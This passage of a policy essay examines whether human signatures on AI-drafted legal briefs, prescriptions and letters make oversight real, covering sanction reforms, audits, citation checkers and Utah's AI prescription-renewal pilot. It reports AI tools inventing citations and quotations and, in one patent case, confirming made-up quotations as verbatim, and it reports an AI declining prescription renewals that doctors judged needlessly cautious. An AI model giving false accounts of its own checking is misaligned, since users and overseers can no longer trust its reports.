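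Reviewers' own mistakes matter more as AI improves, because there is more good work to spoil. If 2% of documents contain errors, a reviewer who finds 90% of them corrects 18 documents in every 1,000. But if the reviewer introduces a serious error into more than about 1.8% of the 980 documents that were already right, checking does more harm than good. At an error rate of 20%, that threshold rises to 22.5%. A careful lawyer who replaces a fake citation is unlikely to do such damage, but someone who second-guesses predictions about people might.

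### Whether signing itself makes people more honest

A signature might work by reminding people of their duty as well as by making them think about penalties. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues published a study in *PNAS* that seemed to show this. They claimed that people reported more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. In one experiment, car insurance customers who signed first appeared to report driving about 10% more miles than those who signed last, although higher mileage could raise their premiums. Government agencies began to adopt the idea because moving a signature line costs almost nothing.

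In 2020 the original researchers, together with Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans, reported in the same journal that signing first made no difference to honesty in any of six new experiments. Five tested variations of the idea on 4,559 people, and the sixth repeated an original laboratory experiment with 1,235. In August 2021 the research blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. For example, the reported mileages were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000, whereas real drivers' mileages cluster around typical distances. *PNAS* retracted the 2012 study the next month.

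The failed replications compared signing first with signing last, so they don't show that signatures have no effect. Their participants were also reporting on themselves, so they already knew the truth. A lawyer who signs an AI-drafted brief, by contrast, may believe it is correct and need a reason to check. Still, the best-known evidence that a signature can easily improve honesty has been discredited, and lawmakers shouldn't assume that a solemn declaration above the signature line will make anybody read more carefully.

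### Ben Green's argument that people cannot do the job

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks the problem is more fundamental than incentives. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of such systems. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that an official be able to overrule the software, and some require the official's involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that people can't perform the oversight these policies expect. They defer to bad advice from the software, overrule good advice and often can't tell the two apart. Explanations of the software's output don't reliably help, and can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

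Green also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and that official can then take the blame for the software's mistakes. Green would put the burden on agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, they would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could review both.

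One reply is that the argument depends heavily on the task. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. An official can't look up the answer and may not learn it for years. By contrast, most of the lawyers who signed briefs with invented cases could easily have found the errors and didn't try. Their failure fits the model, in which people neglect a task because they gain too little from it, better than it fits Green's claim that people can't do it.

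Others reply that better working conditions can make oversight effective. Sterz and colleagues treat effective oversight as achievable if the overseer meets their four conditions, and the radiologists in the Swedish screening trial came close to meeting them. Green could accept this example with little change to his position, because the researchers tested the whole arrangement in a randomised trial, which is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce. Hardly any signature rule has undergone such a test.

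*Humans in the Loop*, a 2023 law review article by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, observes that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. The person may also be there to explain a decision, treat someone with dignity, slow a process down or accept liability. A signer who misses an error can still do some of these jobs. In *Business Guides*, for example, the signatures showed the court whom to sanction. *Humans in the Loop* also warns that lawmakers often fail to say which job they have in mind, and that adding a person to an automated process can make it worse.

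This reply justifies signatures as a way of assigning responsibility, but it doesn't answer Green's point about false reassurance. Readers of a scientific paper see its authors' names and reasonably assume somebody has opened the references. "Most people assume someone is checking," Topaz told ThePrint.

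## Changing the rules: stricter review duties, machine checks, or no human signature

Lawmakers can try to make signers check what they sign, let software do part of the checking, or stop requiring the signature. Courts, regulators and companies have begun trying all three.

### Rodriguez's four changes to Rule 11

In the model of the signer's decision, a signer gains by checking when p × d × q × S exceeds c. Here p is the chance of a serious error, d is the chance that checking finds it, q is the chance that somebody traces it to the signer, S is the signer's loss if that happens, and c is the burden of checking. Rodriguez concluded from the 50 rulings he examined that Rule 11 sanctions don't deter lawyers, and he proposes four changes that mostly raise q and S.

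He wants the committee that advises on the rule to spell out what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves. Lawyers would have to confirm that every authority exists and supports their point, and review any AI-written argument for logic, clarity and merit. They could not delegate these checks to a colleague, a paralegal or a machine. The Tenth Circuit's new rule requires a similar check of sources. A specific list makes a breach easier to prove, which raises q. It also raises c for a signer who used to rely on a careful colleague and must now repeat that colleague's checks.

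Judges would also apply the same objective test of reasonableness whether they or an opponent raised the violation. That would end the Second Circuit's bad-faith requirement, which spared Michael Cohen's lawyer from sanctions, and the "akin to contempt" standard in the Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits. The Second Circuit feared that a lower standard would make lawyers hold back arguments worth making. That is a fair concern about novel legal theories, but it doesn't apply to invented cases, which nobody has a good reason to file.

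The most contentious change would remove the 21-day withdrawal period for filings that cite nonexistent authorities. Rodriguez gives the example of a lawyer who finds invented cases in an opponent's brief and has to wait 21 days before filing a motion for sanctions. If the opponent withdraws the citations in that time, he avoids the motion and can do the same thing in his next brief. Under Rodriguez's draft, the lawyer could file at once, with a sworn statement of how she had searched for the cases. The judge could treat a prompt withdrawal as a reason for leniency, but it would no longer block the motion. Rodriguez expects the objection that this would discourage zealous advocacy, and replies that citing fake law isn't advocacy.

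The draft is narrower than he seems to intend. He writes in his explanatory note that it covers invented quotations and other false statements of law, but the proposed text mentions only "non-existent legal authorities". In the Overstock case it would have covered *Hockett*, which did not exist, but not *Liquid Dynamics*, a real decision that the brief misrepresented. The change might also matter less than he expects, because judges raised sanctions themselves in all 50 of his cases, and the 21-day waiting period doesn't apply when they do. We can't tell from his sample whether the waiting period rarely protects anyone or whether it discourages opponents from filing motions at all.

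Finally, a rule change could let judges acting on their own initiative order the offender to pay the other side's legal fees, which Rule 11 now allows only after a motion. This would raise S considerably. In *Mattox*, the Oklahoma case, the fines came to $6,000 and the fees and costs to $23,495.90. The change would also raise q, because opponents who expected to be paid for their time would have more reason to look for errors.

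Even these sums may be too small. In the earlier example, a lawyer whose AI makes a serious error in 2% of drafts would have to face a penalty of about $67,000 before a $600 check is worthwhile. Adding the *Mattox* fees to a $10,000 loss comes to only half that. Larger awards also give lawyers more to fight over. The 1983 version of Rule 11 produced so many side disputes about sanctions that its drafters added the 21-day period in 1993.

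None of the four changes would help with invented cases in disputes over discovery, which Rule 11 doesn't cover. For that reason, an Alabama judge had to rely on other powers in 2025. Jessica Gunder, a law professor whom Rodriguez cites, considers this exclusion one of several reasons the rule is inadequate for AI. Raymond Brescia, another law professor, sees sanctions as only part of the answer and would add rules that make lawyers disclose AI use before anything goes wrong.

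### Audits, limits on volume and planted errors

Rodriguez's changes would work less well as AI improves, because signers have little to fear from a penalty for errors when errors are rare. A regulator could instead penalize signers for not checking. Suppose it picks signed documents at random and asks each signer to show that they opened the sources. A signer who can't loses S, even if the document has no errors. If the audit reliably reveals who didn't check, a signer will check whenever the chance of an audit times S is greater than c. With a $10,000 penalty and a $600 check, auditing just over 6% of documents is enough, however good the AI becomes.

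Courts and licensing boards already accept the principle, as *Bock* and the ban on plan stamping show. But random audits need auditors, and lawyers would object that their research files are confidential. The threat of an audit would also keep people checking after the AI had become so reliable that the checks prevented too little harm to justify the work.

Audits depend on records of who opened which file, for how long, and what they changed. Most software can easily keep these records. They make a missing review easier to prove, which raises q, but people can leave a file open while they do something else, or make trivial edits. Employees may also resent having their reading timed. A written procedure is even weaker evidence of review. Christopher Joe had to file a certificate outlining his firm's procedures after the Overstock sanctions, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI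 Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026). Such a certificate can't show that anyone follows the procedures.

A limit on how many documents one person may sign works by changing c, which is mostly the value of what else the signer could do with the time. US law set a similar limit in medicine after newspapers reported in the 1980s that overworked technicians were missing cervical cancers. It limited each technician to 100 slides in 24 hours and required laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the cases they had called negative.

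If Ralph Gulko's firm had needed ten minutes of a lawyer's time for each debt complaint, the 673 he reviewed in a day would have occupied about 16 lawyers for seven hours. The firm would have had to charge more or sue fewer people. But such a minimum wouldn't ensure that anyone read the complaints, because a firm could meet it by hiring more lawyers who sign without reading, and the Overstock briefs had five signers.

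Airports test screeners more directly, with software that occasionally inserts the image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener misses it, a message reveals the test. Supervisors can see how often each screener spots the inserted images. Similar software could put an invented symptom into an AI-drafted message or a wrong diagnosis code into an insurance refusal, then remove the error before the document went out.

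Planted errors raise p as the signer experiences it, and they may also raise d, because people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common. In laboratory experiments that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007, short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people stay alert during long stretches with few targets.

The tests change a signer's calculation only if failing them has consequences. If missing a planted error costs the lawyer in the example as much as missing a real error that is traced, planting errors in about one document in 18 makes checking worthwhile at a 2% error rate. If a missed test costs only $1,000, more than half of all documents would need a planted error. Planted errors suit hospitals and insurers, where documents pass through a central queue that can intercept the errors. A lawyer who practises alone has nobody to plant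 them. The tests also cover only the kinds of mistake their designers thought of. American airports already used test images in 2015, when undercover investigators got mock weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, as ABC News reported.

| Reform | Effect on the signer's calculation | Main cost or objection |
|---|---|---|
| A list of required checks | Raises q and c | Signers repeat colleagues' work |
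| An objective test and no 21-day escape | Raises q | May discourage unusual but honest arguments |
| Fee awards on the judge's initiative | Raises S and q | More disputes over money |
| Records of time and changes | Raises q | Surveillance; records that are easy to pad |
| Limits on volume | Lowers c | Higher prices; more nominal signatories |
| Random audits of the review | Makes the incentive independent of p | Auditors' time; confidentiality |
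| Planted errors | Raises p and perhaps d | Reviewers' time; a test error could escape |

The evidence for these measures comes from other kinds of work. Nobody appears to have tested them in a controlled trial on people who sign AI-drafted legal documents.

### What a citation checker can confirm

Software can check whether a cited case exists, because this takes no legal judgement. A program extracts each citation from a brief, looks it up in a database and compares the case names. It can then search the opinion for the quoted words. The Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, has offered a free lookup tool since 2024. A court could run such a tool on every filing at almost no cost and send the results to both sides. This would particularly help judges when litigants represent themselves.

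Databases lack some recent and unpublished decisions, so a court that automatically rejected unmatched citations would turn away some honest filers, and a warning would be safer. Automatic checks could also hide careless work from judges. When judges find an invented case today, they can infer that nobody opened the cited authorities and can distrust the rest of the brief. If software removes invented cases before filing, judges lose that clue, but any misdescribed real cases remain in the brief.

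Somebody has to read the opinion and the argument together to find those. Another AI system can attempt this, and GPT-5 caught most of the errors that Liu and colleagues planted in old briefs. But a second AI failed badly for Brian Mitchell, a patent lawyer.

Mitchell represented Magpul, a maker of firearm accessories, in a lawsuit over two patents on ammunition magazines. He had to propose definitions for ten terms and support them with quotations from the patents and the record of their examination. According to Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI*, he uploaded the documents and asked an AI tool to find supporting passages, confirm that the quotations were verbatim and double-check its work. He then gave the results to a different AI. He told the judge that this "compounded the problem". Only two of the 48 citations were real.

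The opposing lawyer estimated the cost of sorting out the mistakes at around $10,000 and said the case was worse than earlier ones because the AI had made up evidence instead of precedents. The USPTO publicly reprimanded Mitchell in August 2026. *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites* (Nikolaidis, 2026) describes this as the Office's first such order.

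Mitchell had the source documents on his computer, so an ordinary text search would have exposed the false quotations. A language model asked whether a quotation is verbatim can answer "yes" without comparing the words. Adding a second model gives less protection than it seems to if both miss the same false quotations. If two tools each miss 10% of false quotations independently, only 1% get past both, but nearly all of Mitchell's false quotations got past both.

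Existing rules don't allow his approach to replace reading. Under 2024 USPTO guidance, whoever presents a signed paper must review it, regardless of how they prepared it. An accompanying notice, quoted by ML Strategies, adds that "Simply relying on the accuracy of an AI tool is not a reasonable inquiry."

### What a proof checker leaves for people to do

Mathematicians have a much more trustworthy machine check in Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write out every step of a proof. A small core program then tests whether each step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. If any step doesn't, Lean rejects the proof, however convincing it looks.

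In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers who proposed it, wrote that month that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have also gone through and understood it. Lean had checked that each step was valid, so the experts' review was not needed for that purpose.

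People still have to check that the statement Lean proved is the one they meant. The theorem concerns what a quantum computer can do on most inputs, so if a definition had mistakenly covered only a few easy inputs, Lean could have certified a correct proof of a much less interesting result. But the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so an expert has time to read them carefully.

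Lawyers can't work this way, because no set of fixed rules determines whether a precedent supports an argument. Engineers come closer, because software can confirm that a footbridge will carry a specified load. The engineer can then concentrate on questions the software can't answer, such as whether the load is realistic and whether anybody tested the soil. A board that trusted the software could ask the engineer to certify those assumptions instead of every calculation, which would be a smaller task than reviewing the whole design.

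### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began an experiment that could eventually remove the doctor's approval from many routine prescriptions. Technically, neither state nor federal law allows an AI program to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it would not intervene. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state also agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic, the company involved, as long as Doctronic keeps to a contract with safety and privacy terms.

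Patients in Utah can renew a prescription through Doctronic's AI system by choosing one of about 190 medicines, answering some questions and paying $4. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the system to renewing existing prescriptions for up to 90 days. It can't start a new medicine, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) says this phase covers the first 250 requests in each group of medicines, and that doctors review the next 1,000 after the renewals have gone out. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the later phases as a check of 10% of cases, followed by random sampling.

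Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. Overall, 97% of the recommended renewals had at least one doctor's approval. This appears to be the figure behind Doctronic's public claim of 97% agreement with human doctors. It includes renewals that one of the two doctors had doubts about.

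The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Doctors thought it was right in 69% of these and too cautious in 31%. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. That would spare some patients needless delay but could let through renewals that a doctor should stop.

The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Like Gulko comparing two screens of his client's data, they could easily miss something the AI never asked about, such as a recent blood test. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to a patient's existing health records.

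About three months into the pilot, the state said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incident. It also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. An outside team had found vulnerabilities that a determined user might exploit, but the Office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

The AI has still completed too few renewals to reveal rare harms. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, Nonalgorithmic reports, citing data published by the radio station KUER. Even if 600 renewals produce no injuries, the true injury rate could still be as high as one in 200, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases. Doctors were also still approving every renewal seven months after launch, so the results to that point don't show how the AI performs without a doctor's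 signature.

In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the program's immediate suspension and said it had learned of the partnership only after the system was live. The state's AI office has since set up a joint working group with the board. In October, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that the experiment had grown to include pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

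### A bill for AI prescribers and an AI law firm

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would change the law permanently instead of waiving it. It would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe a drug if a state statute authorised the system to prescribe that drug and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised the technology. The FDA requirement would give patients some protection that Utah's waiver doesn't, but the bill doesn't name anyone who would be responsible for a bad prescription.

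Representative David Schweikert introduced H.R. 238 in January 2025. By April 2026 it had no cosponsors and had not moved beyond its first committee, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 238*. Stewart (2025) reports in *This Bill Could Make It Legal for AI to Prescribe Medicine* that doctors who study AI want more research before a system writes prescriptions, if one ever should.

England has allowed an AI-based law firm to operate without making the AI a lawyer. In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which covers England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The software writes reminder letters for as little as £2 and can take a claim as far as trial. Many small businesses write off such debts because a solicitor would cost more than they could recover.

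The regulator required several safeguards. The software can't propose case law, which removes the main source of invented citations. It takes no step without the client's approval. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything it produces, and the firm must carry insurance. Philip Young, a founder, told the Financial Times that he was checking every output at first and planned to move to checking samples. A person must also still sign the claim, because English court rules require a statement that its facts are true, which the client can sign.

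Garfield's solicitors are therefore accountable for the system as a whole, instead of vouching for each letter after reading it. This is more honest than signing thousands of letters they haven't read, and it gives them a reason to find faults that affect many clients at once. The regulator promised to monitor the firm closely, but no independent figures on its error rate appear to be public.

### The case for removing the signature and the case for keeping it

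The strongest practical argument for removing the signature requirement is the burden it puts on patients. Renewing a prescription through a doctor can require an appointment, time off work and a fee, and some patients stop taking the medicine instead. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that such lapses cause 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. These company figures don't show how many people a $4 renewal would save. But a requirement that adds an hour's delay and no real review harms patients without any benefit.

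Removing the signature requirement would also end the false comfort that worries Ben Green. Without a doctor's name on the renewal, the company would have to defend the system itself. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, said applicants also argue that the legislators who wrote the old rules probably didn't intend to block this kind of technology.

A harmed patient still needs someone to sue, but that can be the company instead of a signer. Utah's waiver concerns discipline by the state, not lawsuits by patients, and Politico reported that Doctronic had bought malpractice insurance for its AI. Insurance pays for injuries, but it doesn't put any individual's licence at risk, and the fear of losing a licence is part of what makes a careful professional refuse to sign.

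A human signature also limits how fast mistakes can spread, provided the signer has time to look at each request. If an update made the software overlook a dangerous combination of medicines, it could renew thousands of prescriptions before anybody noticed, whereas a doctor who reads each request might stop after three. A doctor who signs in bulk, as Cigna's reportedly did, does not slow such mistakes at all.

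Even an empty signature requirement has some value because courts and lawmakers can add duties to it. American courts came to require that a lawyer whose name appears on a debt collection letter be meaningfully involved in it, and Florida extended its signature rule to cover invented citations. Without such a rule, lawmakers would have to impose a new duty on companies that had set their prices assuming there would be none.

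On balance, removing the human signature makes most sense where mistakes show up quickly and are easy to reverse, and where an insured company must pay for them. A £2 reminder letter fits that description well, but prescription renewals fit it less well because a patient who should have had a blood test may feel fine for months. Utah's plan to reduce review in stages is therefore sensible, provided the state requires real results before each step. The state should also make sure clinics can take the work back, which will be harder if they have already let go the staff who handled renewals.
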